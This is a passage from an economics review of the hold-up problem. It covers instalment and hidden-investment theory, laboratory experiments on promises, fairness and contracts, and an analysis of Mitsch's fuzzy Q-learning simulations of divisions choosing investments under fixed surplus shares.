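The theory applies only if the parties can increase their investments during the talks, both can see those investments, and each expects the other to catch up. Mitsch's divisions lack that kind of foresight. Che and Sákovics found that inefficiency can remain even among patient parties when a party's share would not cover the cost of its investment. The seller with a tenth of the surplus is right at the boundary of such cases.

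### Paying in instalments

*A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) models a buyer that can take the whole benefit of a seller's investment without paying. A seller that invested everything at once would get nothing back, so it invests nothing. But if the seller invests in small instalments, and waits for the buyer to repay each one before making the next, a buyer that fails to repay loses all future instalments.

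An instalment cannot be larger than what the buyer still hopes to gain from the rest of the project. That gain shrinks as the project nears completion, so the instalments must shrink too. In Pitchford and Snyder's numerical example, an investment of k is worth 2√k to the buyer, so the efficient investment is 1 and yields a net gain of 1. After each instalment, the relationship has a 10 per cent chance of ending for outside reasons. The first instalment is 0.20, and their formula gives 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04 for the next four.

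The pair gets 70 per cent of the first-best gain even if the relationship ends after one instalment, and 90 per cent on average. Total investment approaches 0.81 but never reaches 1. Solving the example for other risks shows that the average gain, as a share of the first-best gain, always equals the chance that the relationship survives an instalment. If that chance were 50 per cent, the pair would get half the first-best gain on average.

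Breakdown risk has much the same effect here as impatience, since both reduce the value of later instalments. Pitchford and Snyder wrote that their analysis would be similar with discounting in place of breakdown risk, if the buyer enjoys the benefits as the investment proceeds. A myopic buyer would keep the first instalment and pay nothing, so the seller would not start investing.

They noted that this solution fails if the parties know which instalment is the last, because the buyer would not repay it, and the earlier payments would then unravel. A fixed cost of inspecting each instalment causes the same problem, since it eventually exceeds what remains to be gained. A small amount of goodwill can prevent the unravelling, for example if the seller is willing to hammer in the last nail for free. Many investments also cannot be divided. A seller that has to spend the full 8 before the unit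 fits the buyer's needs has no useful first instalment to offer.

### Hiding the investment

*Unobservable investment and the hold-up problem* (Faruk Gul, 2001) shows that secrecy can protect a selfish investment, but this result also depends on patience. We can see how it works by changing the example so that the *buyer* can secretly spend 8 to raise its own value for the unit from 10 to 22, and the seller makes all the offers.

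With a single offer, hiding the investment doesn't help. If the seller were sure that the buyer had invested, it would charge 22, and the buyer would lose the 8 it had spent. If the seller were sure that the buyer had not invested, it would charge 10, and the buyer would gain 4 by investing. In equilibrium both therefore randomise. The buyer invests 45 per cent of the time, and the seller charges 10 with probability two thirds and 22 otherwise. Sometimes the seller asks for 22 from a buyer that has not invested, and they don't trade. On average the pair makes 10, the same as if the buyer never invested. *Two-sided Unobservable Investment, Bargaining, and Efficiency* (Akçay, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2016) summarises Gul's result in the same way, saying that with one offer, hiding the investment leaves the inefficiency as large as before.

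Repeated offers change this because when the buyer refuses a high price, the seller has more reason to think the buyer has not invested, and lowers the price. A buyer that has invested can wait for the reduction. If the next offer comes almost immediately, the buyer loses very little by waiting, so the seller cannot hold out for 22. As the time between offers approaches zero, the buyer almost always invests and the two together make about 14, the most they can.

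The buyer gains little from this, because it has to remain roughly indifferent about investing, or the seller would know whether it had invested. The seller therefore leaves it about 8 to cover its cost and keeps the rest. A myopic buyer would not wait. It would accept any price below 22, so the seller would have no reason to lower the price after a refusal.

In the exception that Pei and Vairo found, both sides try to look stubborn, and the seller may secretly adopt a technology that lowers its production cost. The buyer may then offer a price between the old and new costs, which only a seller that has adopted the technology could accept at a profit. This lowers the seller's reward for adopting, so a larger benefit from the technology can make adoption less likely.

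Akçay and colleagues extended the problem to hidden investments by both parties in an item that only one of them will eventually own. They found that the eventual owner invests efficiently if the trading rules are the best possible given what each party believes about the other. This result doesn't carry over to the two divisions, because both of their investments add to the value of the same trade.

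### What to expect from learning agents

The table gives the investment that the theory predicts for each division in the symmetric two-division model under different experimental designs. Both divisions have the same discount factor.

| Design of the experiment | Both myopic (0) | Both patient (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Each step is a complete deal, with no memory of earlier ones | 4 | 4 |
| The return arrives one step after the cost | 0 | 3.53 |
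| The divisions alternate offers, and the seller goes first | Seller 8, buyer 0 | Seller 4.21, buyer 3.79 |
| The divisions deal repeatedly and see the last investments | 4 | From 4 up to 10 |
| The divisions can keep investing until they agree | 4 | From 4 up to 8.70 |

If patience matters because the return comes later than the cost, investment should rise gradually with the discount factor and stay below 4. Moving the return into the same step as the cost should remove the effect. If patience matters because it affects bargaining power, giving the two agents different discount factors should matter more than changing both together, and the more patient agent should invest more. Fixing the shares should remove that effect.

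If short-sightedness matters because of future deals, investment can rise well above 4, but only when agents can respond to their partner's past actions. Hiding previous investments, or giving each agent a new partner every round, should bring investment back to 4 at any discount factor. If investments are limited to steps of 5, investment should change only above a discount factor of about 0.62.

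In Mitsch's design, the cost and the return fall in the same step, the shares are fixed, and each division makes one investment decision per round. So of the explanations considered here, only future deals could lead patient divisions to invest close to 10. Their discount factor of 0.9 is high enough for a trigger strategy to work, but they would still have to learn one by trial and error.

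## What people do when they invest first and bargain afterwards

People invest more than theory predicts, even with a partner they will never knowingly meet again. In one-off laboratory games where backward induction predicts no investment, usually between a third and two fifths of the players who could invest did so. Where their average return can be calculated, these investors lost money. Promises, the power to destroy the product, and a contract that in theory should have made no difference each raised investment.

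### The 8, 10 and 22 game with human players

Hoppe and Schmitz recruited 960 participants for the experiment that supplied the 8, 10 and 22 example. The amounts were in euros, and each pair played once. Both parties first decided whether to take part or, where there was a contract, whether to sign it. If either declined, both earned nothing. The seller then chose whether to adapt the unit, and the buyer saw the choice. Yao and colleagues list the results for four treatments:

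| Contract | Prediction | Pairs in which the seller invested | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the buyer makes a single offer | No investment | 22 of 53 | 41.5% |
| Fixed price of 15 | No investment | 15 of 64 | 23.4% |
| Option to buy at 15, with no renegotiation | Investment | 50 of 55 | 90.9% |
| Renegotiable option to buy at 15 | No investment | 43 of 64 | 67.2% |

The option without renegotiation worked almost as predicted. The fixed price did badly, but buyers trusted sellers more than theory predicts. A buyer who expects the seller to save the 8 by not investing should refuse to sign, yet 46 of the 64 pairs signed. A buyer who signs gains 7 if the seller invests and loses 5 otherwise, so signing is profitable on average only if at least 42 per cent of sellers invest. In the pairs that signed, 33 per cent of sellers invested, and buyers lost about 1 on average.

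Investment was 26 percentage points higher with the renegotiable option than without a contract. This is surprising because the buyer can ignore the option and offer 1, just as it could without a contract, so investment should be the same in both treatments. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 8 to 43 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is an unlikely explanation. The renegotiable option produced about half the improvement that the strict option did.

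*Relationship-specific investment and hold-up problems in supply chains* (Haruvy, Katok and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Davis and Leider (2013) in which an option contract also reduced the hold-up problem in a less rigid setting. A supplier invested in capacity before knowing demand, and the two sides could then exchange many offers. The negotiated wholesale price tended to fall in the middle of the available range, away from the price that would have led to efficient investment. Davis and Leider called this "superficial fairness".

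### Promises and threats

In the standard theory of a one-off game, messages have no effect, because a selfish player breaks a promise whenever breaking it earns more money. Ellingsen and Johannesson tested this in *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004) with 103 pairs of business and economics students in Stockholm. A seller could spend 60 Swedish kronor, about 8 dollars at the time, to create 100. The buyer then proposed how to divide the 100, and the seller accepted or rejected the proposal. If the seller rejected it, the buyer got nothing and the seller lost 60. Each person played once, anonymously.

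In one treatment the players could not communicate. In another, the seller could send a written message along with the investment decision. In the last, the buyer could send one before the seller decided.

| | No messages | Seller can write | Buyer can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Sellers who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Average offer to the seller | 48.57 | 63.33 | 70.00 |
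| Investor's average profit | −12.86 | −6.43 | 8.75 |

Even without messages, the most common offer was 80, which repays the 60 invested and splits the remaining 40 equally. Four of the 14 buyers who faced an investor offered this amount. Others offered very little, and three investors rejected their offers, including two who turned down 10. Investors lost 12.86 kronor on average, far less than the 59 they would have lost if buyers had offered 1 krona.

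When sellers could write to buyers, nine of the 21 sellers who invested threatened to reject any offer below the split they suggested. Five of them were offered less anyway, and only one rejected the offer. Another, who had threatened to refuse anything under 80, accepted 30.

Promises were much more reliable. Buyers made 17 explicit promises of 80 or 70. Ten sellers invested after receiving one, and all ten buyers kept their word. Those sellers made an average profit of 17. The six who invested without an explicit promise lost 5 on average, because one of them rejected an offer of 20.

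The samples are small. The increase in investment from 35 to 64 per cent is statistically significant, but the increase to 53 per cent is not. The sessions with messages also took place during seminars, and participants were paid a lower participation fee, so the comparison between the two kinds of message is more reliable than the comparison with no messages. Still, buyers' messages significantly raised both offers and investors' profits.

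### When neither side has the last word

Hold-up is most severe when the buyer makes the only offer. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Is There a Hold-up Problem?*, replaced that offer with a demand game. After the seller invested, both parties simultaneously claimed part of the total. If the claims added up to no more than the total, each party received its claim. Otherwise, both received nothing.

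This game has many equilibria. With 100 to divide, claims of 80 and 20 are best responses to each other, and so are claims of 30 and 70. A seller who has spent 60 profits if the seller's share is 80 but loses money if it is 30. Efficient investment is therefore possible in theory, but it isn't guaranteed, because the parties may not coordinate on claims that make it worthwhile.

Without communication, investment was low and the parties' claims often failed to match. A message from either party helped, though some pairs still failed to coordinate. Those that did coordinate mostly reached fair outcomes. Sellers did at least as well when the buyer wrote the message as when they wrote it themselves. In the demand game, messages seem to help the parties choose among several equilibria, while in the single-offer game they seem to lead buyers to give up money they could safely have kept.

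An experiment by Steven Hackett (1994) comes closer to the two-division model because both parties invest. As Haruvy and colleagues describe it, each player's investment raised the joint surplus at a private cost, chance also affected the outcome, and the players then bargained, with either able to veto a deal. The split of the surplus varied with how much each had invested.

That matters for any model with a fixed sharing parameter. In the symmetric two-division model, each division receives half of the surplus and invests 4. If the divisions instead repaid both investment costs out of the surplus and then split the rest equally, each would earn half of the joint profit. Each would then do best by maximizing that profit, and both would invest 10. Hackett's result suggests that a simulation with fixed shares leaves out one way people protect investments, though it doesn't show that people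 go as far as full repayment.

The quality of the non-investing party's outside alternative affected people's investment less than theory predicts. If the alternative is good enough to set the price, the non-investing party receives only the value of that alternative and the investor keeps every further gain, which in theory solves the hold-up problem. According to Yao and colleagues, Sloof, Sonnemans and Oosterbeek (2004) found that investment still stayed below the efficient level in this case. When the alternative was too poor to affect the price, hold-up was milder than predicted.

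### Who controls the finished product

Suppose an artist agrees to paint a portrait for $5,000 and spends $2,000 worth of time on it. The buyer values the portrait at $8,000 but pretends to find it ugly and offers $1,000. The artist can refuse and destroy the painting. A tutor who is offered less than the agreed fee after a lesson cannot take the lesson back, so the student keeps the benefit whether or not the tutor accepts the lower fee.

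*Hold-up* (Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen, 2009) turned these two situations into games and tested them with 60 students at the University of Arizona. If the investor stays out, both players receive $2. If the investor goes ahead and the partner honours the agreed price, both receive $5. If the partner makes the low offer and the investor accepts, the partner gets $9 and the investor $1. If the investor refuses, the investor gets nothing and the partner gets $2 in the painting game or $10 in the tutoring game.

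A selfish investor accepts $1 over $0 in both games, so backward induction predicts no investment in either. The students played five rounds, with the computer choosing a partner at random each time. These are the averages over five sessions:

| | Investor controls the product (painting) | Partner controls it (tutoring) |
|---|---|---|
| Investor went ahead | 76% | 40% |
| Partner honoured the agreed price | 30% | 9% |
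| Investor refused a low offer | 40% | 0% |

The threat of revenge raised investment even though cheating remained profitable. In the painting game, a partner who made the low offer earned about $6.20 on average, compared with $5 for honouring the price. Cheating would have been unprofitable only if investors had refused at least 57 per cent of the low offers. Investors earned roughly the $2 they would have made by not investing. In the tutoring game they earned only about $1.40, so it is hard to see why two fifths kept investing.

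### A classroom game that students learn to play

One teaching experiment seems to favour the standard theory. The Economics Network's *Case 3*, a guide for university teachers, recommends the experiment partly because backward induction "predicts well" in it. The buyer makes an investment that saves it 1,500 as long as it keeps the same supplier. The supplier can then raise its price by 750. The buyer can accept the increase or change supplier, which wastes the investment and costs the original supplier 1,000.

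The game has two parts that differ only in the cost of investing. At a cost of 500, the buyer still makes 250 after a price rise, so it should invest and accept the increase. At a cost of 1,000, it loses 250 after a price rise, so it should not invest. Balkenborg, Kaplan and Miller (2010), in *A simple economic teaching experiment on the hold-up problem*, report a session in which nine randomly matched pairs of undergraduates played ten rounds of each part.

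| Outcome | Investment costs 500 | Investment costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer does not invest | 3 | 61 |
| Buyer invests, supplier keeps its price | 3 | 2 |
| Buyer invests, supplier raises its price, buyer accepts | 68 | 3 |
| Buyer invests, supplier raises its price, buyer changes supplier | 16 | 24 |

The predicted outcome occurred in 129 of the 180 games. Most students learned that investing at the higher cost was a mistake, but 32 per cent still invested, close to the 35 per cent in Stockholm.

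The theory does much worse at explaining what happened after those investments. At the higher cost, suppliers raised the price in 27 of 29 cases, expecting buyers to accept. Buyers switched suppliers in 24 of the 27, which cost them 750 each time. Suppliers who raised the price therefore lost 806 on average, when they could have broken even by leaving it unchanged. Buyers who invested lost 819. Even after several rounds of practice, neither side responded well to what the other did.

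The students underinvested, as predicted, but not for the predicted reason. An investor was supposed to risk having to accept a higher price, but in practice both parties were more likely to end up in a costly fight. The session was small, and the Economics Network notes that buyers did not retaliate in every session. The result is still a reason not to infer from the amount invested alone that players have reasoned backward through the game.

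### Fairness and the cost already sunk

A taste for fairness might explain why buyers share. The usual way to model it comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), who assumed that people dislike unequal payoffs:

satisfaction = own profit − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which one is ahead oneself)

A selfish person has an α and a β of zero. When a buyer in the Stockholm game is ahead of the seller, giving the seller one more krona costs the buyer 1 krona but narrows the gap between them by 2. If β is above one half, the buyer keeps giving until the two profits are equal, which means offering 80.

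What counts as fair depends on whether people include the investment cost. Dividing the 100 equally would give the seller 50, less than the 60 it spent, whereas dividing the profit equally would give it 80, which is the 60 it spent plus half of the remaining 40. In the 8, 10 and 22 game, an equal split of the unit's value also gives the seller too little to make investing worthwhile. If the parties split the profit instead, investing raises the seller's revenue from 5 to 15, which is more than enough to cover the cost of 8. A fair division therefore protects the investment in these games only if the parties take into account a cost that a selfish bargainer would ignore because it is sunk.

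Some buyers clearly cared about the seller's investment. In ordinary games where one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, the most common offers are 40 or 50 per cent, and Western players hardly ever offer more than half. The offers of 80 in Stockholm are hard to explain unless those buyers were compensating the seller for the 60 already invested. The suppliers in the classroom game showed no such concern, and raised the price in nearly every case, even when this left the buyer with a loss.

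Fehr and Schmidt's model also predicts that a seller will never reject an offer of 50 or more, however much it dislikes inequality. If the seller accepts 50, it finishes at −10 and the buyer at 50, a gap of 60. If it rejects, it finishes at −60 and the buyer at 0, the same gap. Rejecting therefore costs the seller 50 without making the outcome fairer. Without messages, no seller rejected such an offer.

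The model can even explain why some sellers invested under Hoppe and Schmitz's fixed price. A seller who takes 15 for an unimproved unit finishes 20 ahead of the buyer. If the seller spends 8 on the investment, both finish with 7. Investing is therefore worthwhile for a seller whose β exceeds 0.4, and Fehr and Schmidt estimated from earlier experiments that about 40 per cent of people have a β of 0.6. Of the sellers with a signed contract, 33 per cent invested.

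Fehr and Schmidt's model explains investment less well when there is no contract. They estimated that 30 per cent of people are selfish. If selfish buyers in Stockholm offered nothing, then even if all the others offered 80, a seller would expect 0.7 × 80 = 56, less than the 60 the investment cost. Ellingsen and Johannesson concluded that the model predicts no investment, but 35 per cent of the sellers invested. They suspected that some sellers enjoyed playing or made mistakes, and left the question open.

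Investment is no easier to justify by profit alone in the 8, 10 and 22 game. A buyer who wants equal profits pays 15 for an adapted unit and 5 for an unadapted one. If the remaining buyers offer almost nothing for either, a seller interested only in money should invest only if at least 80 per cent of buyers are fair. It's doubtful that the 22 sellers who invested expected that many fair buyers, or that they would have been right to.

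This kind of fairness also cannot explain the effect of the renegotiable option. As Hoppe and Schmitz argued, the buyer is equally free to set the price with or without the option. A buyer who cares only about how the payoffs compare should therefore make the same offers in both treatments, and the seller should invest the same amount.

Haruvy and colleagues explicitly allowed for mistakes in a game where the seller pays to make a product without learning whether its quality is high or low. Only the buyer knows the quality, and then offers a high or a low price. A seller who dislikes being behind would want to reject a low price for a good product but might accept it for a poor one, so the seller has to judge how likely the buyer is to be cheating. If players were selfish and made no errors, the seller would never produce anything. A model in which players dislike being behind and sometimes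 make random errors fit the experimental data well. This is a more believable account of behaviour, but allowing for errors also lets a model fit results that would have refuted a stricter one.

Some of what looks like fear of exploitation in such dealings could be ordinary caution about an uncertain return. *Does the Fundamental Transformation Deter Trade* examined how people value the opportunity to enter a relationship that will lock them in with one partner. Participants sold the opportunity for less than it was worth on average. The cause was risk aversion, and the effect appeared even when chance rather than another person determined whether they lost.

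### Revenge and keeping one's word

Reciprocity means repaying kindness with kindness and harm with harm. Dufwenberg and colleagues focused on repaying harm. An investor who receives an insulting offer may be willing to lose money to hurt the partner, and a partner who foresees this may honour the agreement. Investors can take revenge in the painting game but not in the tutoring game, and all three kinds of choice differed between the games in the expected direction.

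The theory also allows a worse outcome in the painting game. If each player expects the worst of the other, the partner would make a low offer, expecting revenge, so the investor doesn't invest. Whether vengeful players solve the hold-up problem therefore depends on what they expect of each other.

But a dislike of inequality would produce much the same results. In the painting game, refusing the low offer changes the payoffs from $1 and $9 to $0 and $2, which shrinks the gap from $8 to $2. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, an investor with an α above one sixth would refuse. In the tutoring game, refusing widens the gap from $8 to $10, so no investor would refuse. The experiment shows that control over the product matters, but not whether the investors wanted to punish the partner or to even out the payoffs.

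The classroom game raises the same problem. Changing supplier always cost the buyer 750 and the supplier 1,750 compared with accepting the price rise. Yet buyers switched after 19 per cent of price rises when investment was cheap and after 89 per cent when it was expensive. When investment was expensive, accepting the increase left the buyer with a loss and the supplier with a gain, a more unequal and more insulting result than when it was cheap. Fehr and Schmidt's estimates would predict about 10 and 40 per cent, so their model correctly predicts more switching when investment is expensive but underestimates both rates. However, buyers chose whether to invest, and those who did so at the higher cost may have been unusually willing to resist a price rise.

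Revenge and a dislike of inequality don't explain why words matter, so Ellingsen and Johannesson added another motive, a personal cost of going back on one's word. This cost would make a selfish person's promises and threats equally credible. For people who also care about fairness, it makes promises more credible than threats. Keeping a promise of a fair split leads to equal profits, while carrying out a threat leaves the seller at −60 and the buyer at 0, which is hard on a seller who hates being behind.

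Suppose, in the model, that breaking one's word feels as bad as losing 10 kronor. This raises the largest believable promise by 20 kronor for a buyer with a β of 0.25, but it raises the largest offer that a seller with an α of 1 would really reject by only 3.3 kronor. The difference is consistent with the ten kept promises and the four abandoned threats. Revenge explains the abandoned threats less well, since a buyer who ignores an explicit threat gives the seller an additional reason to be angry.

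Revenge also doesn't explain why 40 per cent of investors went ahead in the tutoring game, where the investor has no way to hurt the partner. They may have hoped that the partner would return a kindness, a motive that Dufwenberg and colleagues deliberately left out of their model. If so, most were disappointed, because nine in ten partners made the low offer.

Experimenters broadly agree that some concern for other people's payoffs or intentions influences what people do in these games. Bruttel and Eisenkopf (2009) interpret Hackett's experiment, and a later one in which the partner cannot observe investments, as evidence that such preferences play a major role. It is harder to tell which preferences matter, because in most of these games a fair-minded player and a vengeful one have reason to do the same thing.

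### Contracts as reference points

Hoppe and Schmitz explained their surprising result with Oliver Hart and John Moore's (2008) idea that a contract shapes what people feel entitled to. A seller who has signed an option contract at 15 may see 15 as the proper price for an adapted unit. If the buyer lets the option lapse and offers 1, the seller may be offended enough to refuse. A buyer who expects this offers more or exercises the option, which makes investing safer.

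Of the explanations considered here, only this one explains why the renegotiable option would work. Models of unequal payoffs can't explain it, and the model of revenge doesn't obviously explain it either. In the revenge model, the kindness of a choice depends on how it compares with what the person could have done instead, and the buyer could have paid 15 with or without the option.

The entitlement account does not explain the 41.5 per cent of sellers who invested without a contract, since they had no agreed price to feel entitled to. The investment rates alone also cannot confirm it, because sellers with a lapsed option could also have invested more if they misunderstood how little protection the contract gave them. If entitlement is the cause, these sellers should reject low offers more often than sellers without a contract, and buyers should offer them more.

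An adapted unit creates a profit of 14 after the investment cost, and the contract price of 15 splits this equally, giving each party 7. This makes it hard to tell whether signing the contract created an entitlement or just drew both parties' attention to the equal split. An option at 12 or 19 would help to distinguish these explanations, because offers should follow the new price if the contract creates an entitlement, but stay near 15 if it only reminds people of fairness.

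It is also unclear whether the parties have to sign anything, because none of Hoppe and Schmitz's four treatments mentions a price of 15 without making it part of a contract. Yao and colleagues added such a treatment to their version for language models, but we can't infer people's sense of entitlement from its results.

### A longer relationship and a more patient person

Almost all of these experiments avoid lasting relationships on purpose. The students in Arizona and in the classroom game played several rounds with randomly chosen, anonymous partners. They could learn how the game works and what to expect from people in general, but they had no reason to build goodwill because they could not reward or punish a particular partner later.

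Retaliation in the classroom game might have made sense if the buyer had faced the same partner every time. Changing supplier costs the buyer 750 more than accepting the price rise. If this taught the supplier to leave its price alone, the buyer would make 500 in every later round in which it invested. Compared with never investing again, the buyer would recover the 750 within two rounds, and retaliation would be worthwhile with a discount factor of at least 0.6. With random partners, the buyer still bears the 750 loss, but someone else gets the benefit.

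A public record can partly replace a lasting relationship. Haruvy and colleagues found that giving players information about reputation increased investment. A buyer that may never meet the same seller again still has a reason to pay a good price if future sellers can find out what it did. This requires only that the buyer cares about its later deals and that the sellers look at the record.

People also form lasting relationships when they are free to do so. In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) studied laboratory markets in which traders could choose to deal with the same partner again. When no outside party enforced quality, most trade happened within long-term relationships. Traders punished poor quality by ending the relationship, and successful pairs shared the gains generously from the beginning. When contracts were fully enforceable,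 lasting relationships were much less common.

A longer relationship is not the same as a more patient person, so such results are not direct evidence about patience. If the relationship continues after each deal with probability p, and the person's discount factor is γ, the next deal has a weight of p × γ. The two factors therefore have the same effect in the calculations for a trigger strategy, although p describes the situation and γ describes the person.

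When the deal in the 8, 10 and 22 example is repeated, the buyer keeps a promise to pay 9 if this combined weight is at least two thirds. A perfectly patient buyer keeps it if the relationship lasts three deals on average. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.9 needs a continuation probability of 0.74, or nearly four deals on average. If the discount factor is 0.6, the buyer breaks the promise even if the relationship never ends. In a one-off sale, the continuation probability is zero, so the buyer's patience is irrelevant.

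Laboratory experiments mostly vary the situation rather than the participants' patience. The rounds are minutes apart and participants typically collect their money at the end of the session, so impatient people have little reason to behave differently from patient ones. A player might cooperate more in a longer relationship because they have more left to lose. Greater cooperation in longer relationships supports the general logic of repeated dealings, but it doesn't show that patient people invest more than impatient ones.

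A programmer can change a learning agent's discount factor while keeping the partner, the number of rounds and everything else the same. A comparable experiment with people would have to measure beforehand how willing each person is to wait, or space the payments for successive deals weeks apart. It would also have to record which party was patient, because only the buyer's patience matters in the 8, 10 and 22 game.

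## Q-learning agents that invest under a fixed division

Mitsch raised the discount factor from 0 to 0.9 and left the rest of the two-division model unchanged. Whether the added patience helped depended on the divisions' costs and on how they shared the surplus.

### What the divisions know and decide

In every round, the seller and the buyer each choose an investment without seeing the other's choice. The seller then observes the price of its raw materials, and the buyer observes the strength of demand. They share the information they need to work out the best quantity. They then trade that quantity and receive their profits.

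The agents learn only how much to invest, not how to bargain, because a formula sets the quantity and Mitsch fixes the sharing parameter Γ before a run begins. The buyer cannot demand a larger share after the seller has invested, and neither division can refuse to trade.

Neither division ever learns what conditions are typical in the other's market, but each sees both investments from the previous round before choosing.

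Each run starts in a random state. The divisions learn for 1,000 rounds, and Mitsch then records the outcome of another 100. Because the agents choose partly at random, Mitsch runs each case 10,000 times. With that many runs, every average investment has a standard error below 0.1, which is small enough to rule out chance as an explanation for the differences between myopic and patient agents.

### How fuzzy Q-learning picks an amount

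A division can invest any amount from 0 to 50, which is a problem for ordinary Q-learning. Even if the division rounded past investments to whole numbers and considered only 11 possible amounts for its next investment, it would need 28,611 separate estimates, one for each combination. It could try only a small fraction of these combinations in 1,000 rounds.

Fuzzy Q-learning needs only 275 estimates per division. It sorts each past investment into five overlapping categories, from "very low" to "very high", centred on 0, 12.5, 25, 37.5 and 50. An investment of 10, for example, counts as 20 per cent "very low" and 80 per cent "low". Each of the 25 combinations of the two divisions' categories is a rule. For every rule, a division stores 11 estimates, one for each multiple of 5 from 0 to 50.

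Suppose both divisions invested 10 in the last round. Four rules then apply to some degree, and the seller draws one amount from each:

| Seller's last investment | Buyer's last investment | Weight of the rule | Amount drawn | Weight × amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.64 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Low | Very low | 0.16 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Very low | Low | 0.16 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Very low | Very low | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

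The seller invests the total, 8. After the round, it adds its profit to the discounted estimate for the next state and compares the result with the value it expected from the four estimates. It then corrects all four in proportion to their weights. If the result is 10 higher than expected and the learning rate is 0.5, the estimates rise by 3.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2.

Correcting several estimates at once speeds up learning, but a division still corrects each estimate fewer than 15 times on average, because it makes at most four corrections a round for 1,000 rounds. Many of these corrections are small. Mitsch reports that preliminary runs suggested this was enough for the estimates to settle in every case.

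### Equal costs

In the symmetric case, the divisions initially choose at random from the whole range, because every estimate starts at zero. That gives an average investment of 25. They therefore start far above both benchmarks and have to learn to invest less. These are the averages over the last 100 rounds:

| | Investment by each division | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best prediction | 4 | 88 |
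| Myopic agents (discount factor 0) | 5.04 | 87.90 |
| Patient agents (discount factor 0.9) | 9.59 | 93.48 |
| First-best benchmark | 10 | 100 |

Mitsch concluded that myopic agents invest only as much as in the classic hold-up problem, while patient agents invest optimally. The average investments support this conclusion. Patient agents closed 93 per cent of the gap between second-best and first-best investment, but only 46 per cent of the corresponding gap in profit.

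Investment varied a lot around these averages, which lowered joint profit. If both divisions invested exactly 9.59 in every round, their joint profit would be 99.9. If both invested exactly 5.04, it would be 91.8. The actual profits were lower by about 6.5 and 3.9, respectively. Investing too much in one round does not make up for investing too little in another. If both divisions invested 15 in half the rounds and 5 in the other half, they would average the efficient 10, but their joint profit would be only 91.67.

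Some of this variation is between runs. Mitsch gives standard deviations of 0.43 for myopic agents' investments and 3.17 for patient agents'. These appear to describe each run's average over 100 rounds rather than individual investments. If a myopic agent's investments varied by only 0.43 from round to round, that would reduce joint profit by less than 0.1. If the two divisions' choices vary independently, a loss of 3.9 implies a standard deviation of about 3.1 for individual investments. For patient agents, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 3.9.

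The patient agents invested "optimally" only on average across runs. If the investments were normally distributed, as Mitsch describes them, about 45 per cent of these agents' averages were above the efficient amount of 10, and only about a quarter were between 9 and 11. Underinvestment in some runs and overinvestment in others largely cancelled out in the overall average, but both lowered profit.

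Joint profit also has a long tail of low values. It cannot exceed 100, and a minority of the patient runs fell far enough short of that to pull the mean below the median. Patience still raised average profit by 5.6, or about 6 per cent.

### Random choices during the evaluation

In Mitsch's main experiments, the divisions were still trying out different amounts while Mitsch measured them, rather than simply choosing those with the highest estimates. They followed a Boltzmann policy, in which β controls how random the choices are. By the paper's formula, β falls only from 10 to 9.3 during the evaluation.

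We can estimate how this affects a myopic agent. Suppose each division has learned the true average profit from every stored amount and chooses among them with β at 10. It would invest nothing in 31 per cent of rounds, 5 in 45 per cent, 10 in 21 per cent and 15 in 3 per cent. Its average investment would be 4.8, close to the 5.04 in the simulation.

The spacing of the stored amounts also matters, because the equilibrium is 5 rather than 4 if each division has to choose just one of them. The myopic agents seem to have learned the self-interested amount fairly well and then applied it imprecisely, so an average slightly above 4 is not a sign that they had started to cooperate.

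The agents' profit of 87.9 is close to the predicted 88 partly by coincidence. Investing 5.04 instead of 4 would have raised joint profit by 3.8, but the variation in their choices lowered it by about the same amount.

Random choice of this kind cannot explain how much the patient agents invested. Unless today's investment affects later rewards, the same calculation gives an investment of 4.8 at any discount factor, and the patient agents invested about twice that.

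### Very unequal costs

In Mitsch's most lopsided case, where investing costs the seller five times as much and the seller gets a tenth of the surplus, patience had the opposite effect:

| | Seller invests | Buyer invests | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best prediction | 0.74 | 33.33 | 135.80 |
| Myopic agents | 1.93 | 32.85 | 136.87 |
| Patient agents | 1.42 | 26.94 | 127.51 |
| First-best benchmark | 10 | 50 | 166.67 |

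Myopic agents again behaved much as the theory predicts for self-interested parties. For agents that know the true profits but choose with β at 10, the calculated average investments are 1.8 for the seller and 33.3 for the buyer. The seller's average is more than twice the theoretical 0.74, mainly because the seller cannot invest less than zero, so its random errors are mostly upward.

Patient agents did worse than the theory predicts for parties that reason only about their own profit. The buyer invested 19 per cent less than its second-best amount, and joint profit was 9.4 lower than with myopic agents. Most of this difference came from lower average investment. If the divisions had invested their average amounts in every round, joint profit would have been 141.5 with myopic agents and 133.4 with patient ones, or 8.1 lower.

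The buyer's shortfall from its first-best investment of 50 is less informative. The simulation allows no investment above 50, so a buyer that chooses partly at random can miss it only by investing too little. The surprising result is that a patient buyer invested less than 33.33, since random errors could have moved its investment above or below that amount.

### Changing the shares

Mitsch also tested whether headquarters could do better by dividing the surplus differently. The simulations covered seller shares from 0.1 to 0.9 and discount factors from 0 to 0.9, both in steps of 0.1.

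When costs were equal, no other division did significantly better than an equal split. Unequal shares lowered joint profit at every level of patience, but they lowered it more for patient agents, so the advantage of patient agents over myopic ones depended on the division as well as the discount factor.

When costs were very unequal, the recommended share of a tenth for the seller still worked best for discount factors up to 0.4. From 0.5 upwards, headquarters could earn more by giving the seller a larger share. Of the 80 alternatives to the recommended share, 16 produced a statistically significant improvement of at least 1 per cent in one test and 14 in another. Mitsch averaged the successful shares, weighting larger improvements more heavily, and got 0.33. The resulting rule of thumb gives the seller a third of the surplus and the buyer two thirds.

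This rule would be bad advice for rational, self-interested divisions, because the second-best formulas give a joint profit of 127.4 when the seller receives a third and 135.8 when it receives a tenth. The rule is also based on combined results for several discount factors, so it may not give the best split for any one of them.

Mitsch goes further than the evidence in suggesting that such results might help explain why firms tend to give their divisions equal bargaining power even when their costs differ. The rule of thumb is a third rather than a half, it applies only to patient agents, and Mitsch acknowledges that whether people learn like these agents is an empirical question.

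### Market noise and other exploration rules

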